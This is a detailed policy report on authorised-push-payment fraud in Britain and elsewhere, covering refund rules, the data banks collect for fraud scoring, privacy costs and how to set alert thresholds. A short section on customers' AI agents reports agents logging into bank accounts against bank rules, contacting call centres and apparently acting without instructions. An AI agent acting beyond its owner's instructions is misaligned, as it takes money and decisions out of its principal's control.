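Frontier Economics, using data from payment firms, found that the monthly value of APP scams was 21% lower in the first year of the new rules than in April to December 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. Its analysts allowed for a summer peak and included only scams reported within six months, so that older cases had no more time to surface than recent ones. Reported APP losses rose 19% in 2025, but UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counted it on the day the victim paid.

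UK Finance (2026) replied that this method misses investment and romance scams, which victims often discover much later. This is a serious weakness because, in UK Finance's own series, investment scams account for £114 million of the £117 million rise in annual losses between 2023 and 2025. Other losses barely changed, rising from £352 million to £355 million. The disagreement is therefore largely about investment scams that began after October 2024, many of which victims have yet to report.

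Frontier Economics cites data from a firm that represents victims, which suggest that they take up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam. APP losses rose again in the first half of 2026, by 22%, and investment scams were the largest category at £126.3 million. Some of those claims will be for scams that happened before the new rules, but this becomes a weaker explanation for the rise as time passes.

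The study also had no unaffected firms for comparison, because the rules applied to the whole market at once. Its best evidence that the rules caused the fall is that the worst performers improved most. The five firms receiving the most stolen money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five receiving the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, so this pattern probably exaggerates the effect. Interviews still suggest the rules had some effect. One firm said its potential losses had led to a review under its chief executive and called the rules "the main driver behind the investment".

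Some fraud probably moved to payments that the rules exclude. Losses on international payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing. The study estimates the benefit of the rules at £73 million a year and firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million. If the likely savings on scams not yet reported are added and the whole rise in international fraud is attributed to the rules, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The study still projects a net benefit, because fraud would probably have grown without the rules.

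Bankers say that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud" and that the stolen money still reaches criminals. They are largely right about the money. Victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of qualifying claims, so most refunds come from banks' own funds. The claim that reimbursement is not stopping fraud is too strong if it means that liability prevents none. But no refund rule could apply to the platform that sold the advert, and banks can fairly complain that they alone must repay victims.

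#### More liability, more monitoring

Frontier Economics asked 23 payment firms what they had changed since 2023. For both outgoing and incoming payments, the most common answers were more in-house monitoring and profiling of customers, and more use of outside companies' tools. Fraud detection and prevention accounted for £31 million to £42 million of firms' extra annual costs.

Making banks liable for fraud losses may not be a less intrusive alternative to surveillance. A bank that must refund a £20,000 loss has a strong reason to collect any data that might prevent it, and much less reason to consider the privacy of customers whom nobody defrauds. A regulator that imposes liability should therefore also limit the data banks may use to reduce it. Otherwise the refund rule can become the main justification for monitoring that nobody has tested for necessity.

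### Duties on platforms and phone companies

Other governments have spread responsibility more widely, and most tie compensation to a firm's failure to perform specific duties.

| Place | Who has duties | When victims are entitled to money back | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Banks and payment firms; platforms later | Most APP scams on domestic transfers, up to £85,000 | Refund rules in force since October 2024; duties on scam adverts delayed |
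| Australia | Banks, phone companies and digital platforms | When a firm's breach of duty contributed to the loss | Framework law passed in February 2025; duties begin after the government designates each sector |
| Singapore | Banks and phone companies | Phishing that leads to an unauthorised payment, if a firm failed in its duties | In force since December 2024 |
| EU | Banks, with some liability for platforms | When a criminal impersonated the victim's bank, or the bank lacked required controls | Negotiators agreed the text in November 2025; a transition period follows adoption |

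Singapore's framework assigns losses in a fixed order. If the bank failed in a duty, such as imposing a 12-hour cooling-off period after a login on a new device, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in one, for example by delivering texts from unauthorised senders, the phone company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. The framework excludes payments that victims authorised themselves, so it would not help the woman in the investment scam. Singapore deals with platforms separately, under a 2023 law that lets the authorities order them to act against scams.

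Under the EU text, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate the bank that refunded the victim. Financial advertisers would also have to show large platforms that they are authorised. Because a platform would be liable only for fraud it knew about, it would have less incentive to scan every user's messages than if it were liable for all scams.

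The British approach is simpler for victims, who don't have to show what went wrong inside a company. Australia's and Singapore's approach gives regulators more control over privacy, because they can choose duties that need little data, such as sender registration or a cooling-off period. But a firm can fulfil its duties while criminals switch to methods those duties don't cover.

Britain is only slowly extending responsibility for scams beyond banks. The consumer group Which? (2026) says repeated delays have pushed the Online Safety Act's code on paid scam adverts back to 2027 at the earliest. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The consultation will cover, among other things, annual data on the platforms criminals use. Publishing such data would put pressure on platforms without the need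 to collect more about their users.

### The fraud that remains

Investment and romance scams are the hardest to stop with these measures. The victim logs in with her own passkey, the payee's name matches and no impostor is on the line. Advertiser checks could prevent first contact through an advert, but not through a message from a stranger. A payment limit slows the losses, but after weeks of daily conversation with the scammer she may wait for it to expire. Advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays a charge to release a larger sum that doesn't exist, pose the same problem. British losses to them rose 73% in the first half of 2026, to £34 million.

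Payments abroad or into cryptocurrency are another gap, because name checks and refund rules often don't cover them. Mule accounts are a third gap. Stronger identity checks can expose an invented customer but not a student who opens an account with her own passport and then rents it out. To spot that account, the receiving bank would have to monitor the payments that pass through it.

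## Choosing which data to collect

The receiving bank can often spot a rented-out account from its payments alone, because money arrives from strangers and leaves within minutes. Other frauds are harder to detect from payment records, so banks add data about customers' phones, movements and habits. A designer has to judge each type of data separately, by how much extra fraud it helps catch and what else it reveals about customers.

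EU law will soon narrow the choice. The European Parliament (2026) has published the agreed text of the Payment Services Regulation, which obliges payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud and lists the data they may use. The payer's bank may use her account and payment history, her normal login behaviour, the payment itself, session and device data, the payee's details and warnings from other payment firms. The list includes IP addresses, which show roughly where a device is, but does not name precise location or phone-network signals. Some entries are loosely worded, so banks may argue that they cover these too. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that national governments approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but Parliament still had to vote on it again.

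### Payment history

Banks already record every payment, so scoring those records requires no new collection. The records are good for detecting mule accounts and for showing when a customer does something unusual, such as sending her first large transfer to a stranger. They are much less useful for detecting purchase scams, because a payment of a few hundred pounds for a phone that doesn't exist looks like any other purchase.

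Payment records also reveal a customer's private life. EU data-protection authorities have warned that even one transaction, such as a donation to a church or political party, can contain sensitive information, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Open banking rules and GDPR interplay revisited*. Removing names does not solve this. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that the place and day of four purchases could single out 90% of them.

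A fraud model needs much less than the full record. The bank can calculate whether the customer has paid this account before and how the amount compares with her usual transfers, and give the model only those two facts. The model does not need the information that the account belongs to a clinic.

Other laws make payment records hard to delete. *Guidelines on the retention periods of personal data by payment service providers* (2025), from Luxembourg's data-protection authority, the CNPD, allow firms to keep accounting records for ten years and anti-money-laundering documents generally for five years after a customer leaves. But each purpose needs its own time limit, and a firm may not keep data "in case" it proves useful. A firm can therefore lawfully keep a 2017 payment in its accounting archive but be barred from using it in its fraud model. The EU regulation would let firms keep fraud-monitoring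 data for as long as necessary, up to five years after the customer leaves. That ceiling would do little to limit retention for someone who stays with a bank for 30 years.

### Device fingerprints

When a customer opens her banking app or website, software can read the phone's model, operating system, screen size, language and time zone, which together are often distinctive enough to recognise the device next time. An unfamiliar device suggests that a criminal has taken over the account, and one device that controls twenty supposedly unrelated accounts suggests a mule network. Neither sign helps detect authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim uses her own phone. A stolen phone also passes the check, and BioCatch says in its foreword to the UK Finance report that fraud with stolen devices rose 112% in 2025.

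A shared device can show who lives with whom, and large-text or screen-reader settings can hint at a disability. A company that fingerprints devices for several clients could also track one person across those clients. The bank can avoid much of this by having its app create a random code that means nothing to anyone else, and deleting the code when the customer changes phones.

### Typing and swiping patterns

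Behavioural biometrics identify people by how they use a device. The app records how long a finger rests on each key, the gaps between keys, the speed of a swipe and the angle of the phone, then compares them with the customer's earlier sessions. The comparison can catch a criminal who has the right password, or software controlling the phone remotely. Vendors also use these signals against APP fraud, looking for long hesitations or an account number typed in short bursts, as if someone were dictating it.

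The public evidence comes mainly from companies that sell the technology. BioCatch bases its UK figures on more than a hundred million accounts at nine institutions, which shows how widely firms already use this monitoring. BioCatch reports that scam attempts rose 62% in 2025, but it doesn't report how many scams the typing data caught that payment records would have missed.

Typing patterns can also reveal medical information. In 2016 Luca Giancardo and colleagues used the timing of key presses to distinguish 42 people with early Parkinson's disease from 43 people without it, with moderate accuracy. A bank looking only for fraud would not make that diagnosis, but anyone who obtained its raw timings could try. The GDPR counts behavioural data used to identify a person as biometric data, which receives extra protection. The EU regulation would let a bank use these patterns in its own monitoring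 but bar it from sharing them with other firms.

### Location

An app can read a phone's satellite position if the customer allows it, the IP address gives a rough location without a permission prompt, and the phone network can identify which mast the phone is using. A mismatch, such as a login from Manila while the customer's phone is in Leeds, can reveal account takeover or a stolen card. Location data reveals little about an investment scam, because the victim is usually paying from home.

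A location history shows where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and who they spend the night with. In 2013, de Montjoye's group found that four positions, each accurate only to the hour and the nearest mast, singled out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. American courts now protect location records more strongly than bank records.

### Signals from the phone network

Phone companies can answer narrow questions about a customer's line, such as whether the SIM has changed recently. A recent change can be a sign of fraud, because a criminal who persuades the network to move a victim's number to a new SIM will receive the passcodes sent to that number. The answer reveals little else, except perhaps that the customer has bought a new phone.

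Banks can also check whether a customer's line forwards calls. CAMARA, an open-source project that standardises access to phone networks, describes how criminals divert a customer's number and then ask her bank to ring it, so that the bank's safety check reaches the criminal. GSMA (2025), the trade association of mobile operators, describes a service that returns green, amber or red for a line's forwarding status. A supplier tried it out on 3,662 numbers for the currency firm Currencies Direct.

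Data on whether a customer is on a call while paying is more personal. Banks want it because a criminal posing as the police often stays on the line until the money has gone.

#### What passes between the companies

Britain's service for this is Scam Signal, which GSMA's *Mobile and Banking Industries Join Forces to Fight Fraud* (2024) announced with UK Finance in November 2024. Banks can reach it through JT, a Jersey telecoms company, and FICO, an American analytics firm whose software many banks already use. The exchange works like this:

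1. The customer enters a payment, and the bank's own system finds it suspicious.
2. The bank's fraud software sends her phone number through JT to her mobile network.
3. The network checks its live call data. It returns whether a call is in progress, who rang whom, how long the call has lasted and when it began.
4. The software combines this answer with the payment data. The bank can then let the payment go, hold it, send her a tailored warning or phone her.

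Telefónica's *Scam Signal API* lists those four items. Telefónica's earlier guide, *Overview, use cases and case studies on the Scam Signal API* (2025), says the service discloses neither what the callers say nor who the other person is. These are strong protections, because a full call log can reveal sensitive information. In 2016, Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford University could infer a heart condition from one volunteer's calls with a cardiology clinic, a pharmacy and a heart-monitor hotline.

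The bank's query also reveals to JT, and possibly to the mobile network, that a customer is making a payment the bank distrusts, so the contracts should forbid both from keeping this information.

The service could disclose less. The bank doesn't need a call's start time if it knows the duration, and it needs neither if the network can return a single yes or no, such as whether the customer has been on an incoming call for more than ten minutes. Telesign's *Phone ID*, a comparable product, returns true or false for whether a call is in progress.

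Outsiders would find it hard to verify any of this, because GSMA keeps the specification in a private repository. Telefónica leaves the signals out of its guide to avoid helping criminals, although it lists them in its other document. JT's *Stopping fraud with Mobile Intelligence* says the data is used "with the customer's permission" but also announces "a handful of other data attributes" to come. Customers can't give informed permission for data that the company hasn't named. Such additions could extend to other services in the GSMA catalogue of network services, which include location checks, age verification and a score related to a person's credit profile.

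#### Does Scam Signal work?

JT's *Global Telcos Urged to Support New “Scam Signal”* (2025) reports that British banks had 41% fewer people scammed, 44% lower fraud losses and 55% fewer false positives. FICO's *New Technology Can Detect & Prevent Scams in Real Time* gives the same figures more cautiously, as "initial results from a bank", with "up to" before the first two. Neither company states how many payments the trial covered, how long it lasted or what the results were compared with. The bank was also using FICO's system for contacting customers, so better warnings may account for part of the improvement.

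Other published figures are no firmer. GSMA's *Vodafone implements scam signal API* (2025) reports that a pilot with one bank raised fraud detection by 30% in three months. GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025) reports that the service covers 85% of British mobile users and improves detection by up to 40%, with a false-positive rate of "3:1". If that has its usual industry meaning of three genuine payments flagged for every scam, 25% of flagged payments are scams, which would be good for fraud detection.

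The 44% cut in losses is unlikely to apply to APP fraud as a whole. UK Finance traces only 28% of APP losses to telecoms, so stopping all of those scams would cut losses by well under 44%. Some scams that begin online later move to a phone call, and the origin of many losses is unknown. But Telefónica's claim that over 70% of APP scams happen during a call is hard to believe, because 71% of British cases are purchase scams and the same document attributes only 16% of cases to phone calls.

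Criminals can also adapt by calling over an encrypted app, which appears on the phone network only as internet traffic, or by telling the victim to hang up before she pays. Still, FICO reports that one high-street bank found nine victims on its first day of full use, and querying only suspicious payments leaves most customers unaffected. A bank could measure the benefit by requesting the signal for a random half of its suspicious payments and comparing the losses in each half. Scam Signal is promising and intrudes fairly little on privacy, but its effect will be unknown until a bank publishes such a test.

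### Face and voice checks

To open an account remotely, a new customer often photographs her passport and films her face. Software compares the two and looks for signs of a live person, such as a blink or a turn of the head. The check is meant to stop criminals from opening accounts with stolen or invented identities.

Criminals can defeat a selfie check without standing in front of a camera. In an injection attack, they run software that poses as the phone's camera and feeds the bank's app a deepfake video. Checks that look for a screen or a mask find nothing wrong, because the app never films one. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn of "selfie injections" in their UK Finance foreword, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) says flatly that deepfakes can defeat biometric checks, though neither gives a success rate. Banks can respond by verifying that the video comes from the phone's real camera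 or by asking for unpredictable movements, but faster deepfake tools can weaken the movement test.

Voice checks have the same problem, since a bank that recognises customers by voice may accept a cloned voice. UK Finance still calls these checks effective, and telephone-banking fraud losses fell 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million. But UK Finance acknowledges that fewer customers now bank by phone, and the fall in losses does not measure how well the software performs against cloned voices.

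A leaked face or voice record is worse than a leaked password because the customer can't change their face or voice. A photograph can also reveal ethnicity, religious dress or illness. The bank should therefore delete the video once the check is finished and keep the result and any identity documents the law requires.

### Customers' own AI agents

Behavioural monitoring has a different weakness when customers let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them, do their banking. In October 2026, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported that large American banks were finding such agents in customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their login details, against most banks' rules. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions.

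Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* explains that banks built their fraud controls on the assumption that a human is behind every session. A customer's agent may log in from an unfamiliar server and fill in a form instantly, much as a criminal's bot would. If the bank accepts that pattern as normal for the customer, a criminal's agent may pass too. The customer's agent also doesn't hesitate when its owner has been deceived, so the bank loses that sign of a scam in progress.

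It is unclear how common these incidents are. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources and gave no count. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks restricting agents, said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. But American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* cites a survey by the security firm Darwinium in which 52% of banks could not tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% of organisations across industries.

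Several banks have responded by blocking outside agents, while most allow or plan to allow read-only access, so an agent can see an account but not move money. Blocking becomes less practical as more customers want agents to pay bills. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes an alternative in which banks route all agents through one controlled "choke point". The brokerage Robinhood already gives agents separate accounts with isolated funds, spending limits and a switch to shut them off, although it leaves the risk with the customer. Under such a system the agent could use its own key, and the bank would not have to guess from typing speed whether a human was present.

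### Should banks replace lost signals with more data?

If AI can fake a face and make a genuine customer look like a bot, banks might reasonably want more evidence about who is acting and why. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin argue that banks should move beyond fixed checks and combine behavioural data with data pooled from many firms.

This argument is right that a defence which stops working leaves a gap. But faked selfies create uncertainty about who the customer is, and the signed credential in an identity wallet resolves that better than a record of where the customer goes. Similarly, an agent with its own key and a spending limit causes less confusion than one that a bank tries to recognise by its habits. Adding data that AI can also imitate would increase the intrusion without restoring much protection.

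The argument is stronger for APP fraud, where no key can show that a genuine customer has been deceived. A new signal may be the only way to catch some of these scams, so a bank can justify testing one. It should also stop collecting any signal that has failed. If selfies no longer keep out false customers, storing them reduces customers' privacy without any benefit.

### Rules for choosing

The most important rule is to measure what each data type adds. The bank takes a year of past payments, fixes the number of alerts its staff can handle, and compares the losses its model would have caught with and without a data type, such as device data. It should do this both by removing the data type from the full model and by adding it to a model that uses only payment history. If two data types catch the same fraud, each will look useless when removed alone, but removing both would let that fraud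 through. Past payments can't show how criminals will respond, so the bank should also run a live trial, repeat the test every year and drop any data type that no longer helps.

Data that passes this test should be kept in a separate store, under a random code instead of the customer's name, with a log of everyone who opens it. The EU text requires such safeguards for sensitive payment data, including technical limits on reuse. Lending and marketing teams should have no access. A lender might be interested in a customer's hesitation over a payment, but using data collected for protection in lending decisions would penalise customers for being vulnerable.

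Each data type also needs its own deletion date. The limits below are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| Data | What the bank keeps for fraud scoring | When it deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | Amounts, dates and whether the payee is new | After 13 months |
| Device | A random code created by the app | When the customer changes device |
| Typing and swiping | A summary of timings, on the phone where possible | Raw timings after the session; the summary after three months without use |
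| Location | Whether the country matches | After the payment decision |
| Phone network | A yes or no answer | After the payment decision |
| Face and voice | Pass or fail, plus legally required documents | The recording after the check |

Thirteen months is long enough to recognise a yearly insurance payment, and it matches the time British victims have to claim a refund. The bank should make an exception for the evidence behind an alert and keep it until the time for a complaint or claim has passed, because the customer may dispute the bank's decision.

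The EU regulation, by contrast, gives banks a reason to keep more data. A bank that can't prove it monitored a fraudulent payment must generally refund the payer, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping everything. But the bank should be able to prove that monitoring took place with a log of the time, the score, the model version and the main factors behind the result, without keeping the underlying data.

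#### Applying the rules to location

In the earlier example, a score catches 60% of losses with location data and 58% without it. Suppose the bank has two million customers and faces £10 million of attempted fraud a year. Adding only the country of the IP address raises the share caught from 58% to 59.5%, which saves £150,000 a year using data the bank already receives. Adding precise location saves a further £50,000 a year, or 2.5p per customer, but requires continuously tracking two million people. On these invented but plausible figures, only the country check passes.

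A narrower use of precise location could still be proportionate. When someone logs in on a new device and tries to send a large sum, the bank could ask the phone network whether the customer's registered phone is near where she claims to be. The bank would receive only a yes or no for that payment and would not build up a history of her location.

#### Applying the rules to typing patterns

Typing patterns are harder to judge because the amount of extra fraud they help detect depends on the bank's other defences. At a bank that relies on passwords and texted codes, they may help catch many account takeovers. Once customers use passkeys, there are fewer takeovers to catch, and keeping a permanent profile of everyone's typing becomes hard to justify. The profiles will become even less useful as customers use AI agents.

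The case for using them against APP fraud is better, and this use may not require a personal profile. Software on the phone could run only when a customer sets up a new payee, and look for general signs of coaching, such as an account number entered in bursts or a remote-control program running. It would report to the bank that it had found a sign, then discard the timings. This would catch less fraud than continuous profiling, and it would wrongly flag some people who type slowly because of age or disability. A bank that wants the full profile should have to show, in a live trial, how many more victims the profile protects.

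## Scoring payments and setting the alarm threshold

After choosing its data, a bank has to use them to score each payment and decide how high a score triggers an alert. That threshold determines how many innocent customers the bank interrupts.

### How a score is made

The simplest systems use fixed rules, such as "flag any first payment above £5,000 to a new payee". Staff can explain such a rule in one sentence and change it the same day, but criminals can discover the limit just as quickly by trying £5,100 and then £4,900. The rule also ignores whether the customer often sends such sums. Some British payment firms told Frontier Economics that they had moved from limits based only on the amount towards alerts that also consider the type of scam and the customer's risk.

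Other systems train a model on past payments. Each payment has a label, "fraud" or "genuine", and a list of facts as they stood when the customer made it. In one common method, gradient-boosted trees, the software builds a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions that separates the two groups as well as possible. It then adds another tree to correct the remaining errors, and repeats this many times. The score for a new payment is the total from all the trees.

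To convert that total score into a probability, the bank takes past payments with similar scores and counts how many were fraud. If 30 in 1,000 were, a payment with that score has about a 3% chance of being fraud. Statisticians call this step calibration.

Newer models process a customer's whole history. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the online bank Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records, including payments, messages and movements around the app. The model learns to predict hidden parts of a record, such as an amount, from the rest, which requires no fraud labels. Revolut then tunes a small part of the model for each task, including fraud detection, credit scoring, product recommendations and estimating a customer's lifetime value. A bank that wants to keep fraud monitoring separate from lending and marketing could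 not share one model between them in this way.

Network models also use the links between accounts, such as payments or a shared phone. They combine a description of each account with descriptions of the accounts linked to it. A mule account with an ordinary history can then stand out because it shares a phone with five accounts that received stolen money.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these links add at the payments company Ant International. Its model combines customer histories, facts about the current payment and a network of users. Flagging the riskiest 0.5% of past payments caught 10.1% of fraud with all three inputs, 5.5% without the network and 0.7% with the network alone, although results varied considerably between runs. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports a smaller gain from searching for rings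 of linked accounts, which raised the share of all fraud caught from 28.1% to 28.6%. Links therefore work best as supporting evidence, especially because people who live together may share a phone.

### What the fraud records leave out

Many fraud victims never report the crime. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) cites research in which 38% of victims had told neither their payment provider nor any authority. In Britain, only half of APP scam victims ask for their money back, according to Frontier Economics. Others report late, especially after investment scams, so if a model is trained on last year's payments, many scams in the data will be labelled as genuine.

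Blocking a payment also hides whether it was fraud, as Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) point out in *PixSim*, a simulator of Brazil's instant-payment system Pix. If the bank labels its blocked payments as fraud anyway, each new model will learn to flag the same kinds of payment as the old one, even where this is unfair to particular groups.

Whether a payment is labelled as fraud also depends on who judges it. Pix customers contested 0.030% of payments, but payment firms accepted fraud claims for only 0.0056% of all payments. A model trained on complaints would have more than five times as many payments labelled as fraud as one trained on accepted claims, and some of the rejected complaints were probably true.

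Training on unlabelled payments first, as Revolut and Ant do, reduces the number of confirmed frauds a model needs. In two groups of merchants, Ant's pretrained model performed better with a quarter of the labels than the same design without pretraining did with all of them. Pretraining does not correct wrong labels, however. A bank can find out what it is wrongly blocking by letting through a small random sample of payments it would have stopped and refunding any victims.

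### Why most alerts are false

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. It depends on the base rate *b* (the share of all payments that are fraudulent), the detection rate *d* (the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of genuine payments that it flags).

precision = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The Central Bank of Ireland estimates that fraud affects about 1 in 10,000 payments. The table applies that rate to a million payments, assuming the system detects 80% of fraud.

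| False-positive rate | Frauds | Frauds caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 80 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.05% | 100 | 80 | about 500 | 14% |
| 0.05%, after fraud doubles | 200 | 160 | about 500 | 24% |

A system that leaves 99.5% of genuine payments alone still interrupts more than 60 of them for every fraud it catches. Unreported fraud changes this only a little. If the 100 known frauds were 62% of the true number, and the system caught the unreported ones at the same rate, precision in the first row would be about 2.5%.

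Precision also rises when fraud becomes more common, even if the model is no better. A bank therefore cannot judge a model by precision alone, and a defence that reduces fraud will make its own alerts less precise.

#### How common is payment fraud?

British figures give a similar rate per payment. UK Finance recorded 486,050 APP fraud payments over Faster Payments in 2025. The *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026), from the system's operator, Pay.UK, gives a total of 5.55 billion Faster Payments, so about 1 in 11,400 was an APP fraud payment. Counting the 248,070 APP cases instead gives about 1 in 22,400, because the average case involves about two payments. A bank that scores each payment should use the higher, per-payment rate. Even that rate understates attempted fraud, because UK Finance counts only cases in which the victim lost money.

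Fraud rates also differ sharply between firms. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) identifies a group of firms that accounted for 48% of fraudulent transactions but processed only 10% of consumer Faster Payments. If the average fraud rate were 1 in 10,000 and every firm used the system in the table's second row, precision would be about 43% in that group and 8% elsewhere. The same model and settings may therefore be proportionate at one firm and not at another.

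Published test results can mislead for the same reason. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* reports 85.7% precision at a false-positive rate of 0.167%, but 3.4% of its test payments were fraud. If 1 in 10,000 payments were fraud, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 1.7%. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a fraud detector built on a language model, using data with 5% fraud because its developers kept every fraud and discarded many genuine payments. The paper states that its precision does not represent performance in live use. A designer comparing products should ask for the detection and false-positive rates and calculate precision at the bank's own base rate.

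### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a payment has a probability *p* of being fraud. Flagging it prevents a loss *L* if it is fraud and imposes a cost *C* if it is genuine. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*)

The average British authorised push payment (APP) fraud case cost £2,323 in 2025. If a wrong flag costs £10, perhaps the price of a short phone call, the threshold is a 0.4% probability of fraud. If it costs £200, because a blocked payment leads to a missed deadline or a lost purchase, the threshold is 8%. A bank should therefore set different thresholds for different actions, phoning a customer on fairly weak evidence but refusing a payment only on much stronger evidence.

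These figures assume that every alert on a real fraud prevents the loss. Victims often make the payment anyway, and if alerts stop only half of them, the thresholds rise to about 0.9% and 15%. For a warning screen that takes a few pence worth of the customer's time, the formula would give a threshold below the base rate, so the bank would warn everybody. But customers ignore a warning that appears on every payment, which reduces the saving the formula assumes.

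The threshold should also vary with the amount at risk. If each wrong flag costs £200, the threshold would be 23% for an average purchase scam of £671 and 1.3% for an average investment scam of about £14,900. The threshold for small purchases would be so high that a bank would rarely be justified in blocking them.

The cost of a wrong flag is the hardest number to obtain. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* says that slowing or stopping genuine payments probably has economic and social costs. Frontier Economics lists payment delays and other friction among the costs of Britain's refund rules, but lacked good enough data to quantify the harm. Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume a cost of R$50 plus 2% of the payment for their simulator. For Pix's average accepted fraud claim of R$1,975, that gives a threshold of 4.3%.

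*SecureBank* (2025), a proposal for a bank security system, sets its cut-off by treating a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. Under the formula, a bank with that cost ratio should flag payments with at least a 2% chance of fraud. The paper's cut-off was instead a score of 99.91%, which it warns is not a calibrated probability. A bank that applied the 2% cut-off directly to such scores would flag the wrong payments.

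#### When the bank does not bear the cost

A bank that must refund victims bears *L*, but its customers bear most of *C*. Suppose each wrongly blocked payment costs £200 in total, £10 in the bank's staff time and £190 in harm to the customer. The bank's own threshold is 0.4%, but counting everyone's costs raises it to 8%. The invented figures below divide the million payments in the earlier example by score to show how much this matters.

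| Score | Payments | Frauds | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| High | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Raised | 3,280 | 15 | 0.46% |
| All others | 994,920 | 20 | 0.002% |

At its own threshold, the bank would flag the top three groups, or 5,080 payments. If it counted its customers' costs, it would flag only the top 300 payments. The extra 4,780 alerts would prevent 35 frauds worth about £81,000 and wrongly block 4,745 payments. The bank would gain about £34,000, and its customers would lose about £900,000.

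British rules split the refund between the sending and receiving banks, which weakens the incentive to flag too many payments but does not remove it. A sending bank that bears half the loss would set its threshold at about 0.9%, so it would still flag the second group. A bank that does not refund victims but loses customers whenever it delays a payment will instead flag too few.

Regulators can correct the incentive by making banks compensate people they wrongly block, or by requiring banks to use a published value for *C* when they set thresholds. Either rule would be more precise than a general instruction to avoid unnecessary friction.

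#### Staff limits

A bank also needs enough staff to examine its alerts. Zeimarani and colleagues modelled the Brazilian rule that a payment held for review must go through if nobody decides in time, normally within 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. In one simulated set-up, 52% of alerts expired unexamined. Matching staff shifts to the times when alerts arrived cut this to 2% without extra staff hours. An expired alert delays a customer without protecting anyone, so a bank that cannot review its alerts should raise the threshold or hire more staff.

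### Trials of better models

A better model can catch more fraud with the same number of alerts, or the same amount of fraud with fewer. The firm chooses which, and that choice matters more to innocent customers than the quality of the model does.

Han and colleagues report the most informative recent trial, which Ant International ran. From 8 June to 14 October 2026, Ant randomly assigned 30% of its platform's transactions to a new model or one of two older ones. For the first eight weeks the models only scored payments, so Ant could see which ones later proved fraudulent. The 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for a model built from gradient-boosted trees. The models then made live decisions, each intervening in at most 0.5% of payments, and the new model had 28% lower chargebacks (card payments reversed after a dispute) than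 the tree model. Ant puts the reduction in losses across all the businesses in the test at 37.9%.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of one year with the next, but Ant measured its own product and gives no false-positive rate. If 1 in 10,000 payments were fraudulent, only about 0.6% of flagged payments would be fraud. Most flagged payments would be fraudulent only if fraud affected more than 0.8% of all payments. Ant kept the number of interventions the same, so it used the whole improvement to catch more fraud. The results concern card fraud and may not apply to scams in which victims send the money themselves.

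Another reason to expect a smaller benefit in general use is that Ant randomly assigned transactions, not customers. A criminal whose transaction the new model blocked could try again and reach an older model, so some of the fraud the new model stopped may have moved into the comparison group, exaggerating the difference between them.

Ant also retrained its detectors with simulated fraud. According to *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this found 393 more fraudulent payments at the same 2% screening rate and prevented $9,738 in losses, about $25 per payment. At that amount, even if a wrong flag costs only $1, flagging a payment is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%.

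#### The British payment-network pilot

Pay.UK ran a three-month pilot with a group of banks and three technology companies, Visa, Synectics Solutions and Featurespace. Finextra's *PayUK hails fraud detection pilot results* reports that each company built its own fraud model from past Faster Payments data. *Pay.UK's Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024) reports an average 40% "uplift" in detection at a false-positive rate of 5:1. Like Scam Signal's 3:1, this ratio counts the genuine payments flagged for each fraud, so precision was about 17%. The uplift appears to be the share of fraud the models caught among cases the banks' own systems had missed, since Visa compares its 54% on that measure with the pilot's average of 40%.

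The £112 million is the amount the models would have detected in a year, not money saved, because they did not act on live payments. The pilot supports using little data, because Featurespace says its model needed only the payer, payee, amount and date.

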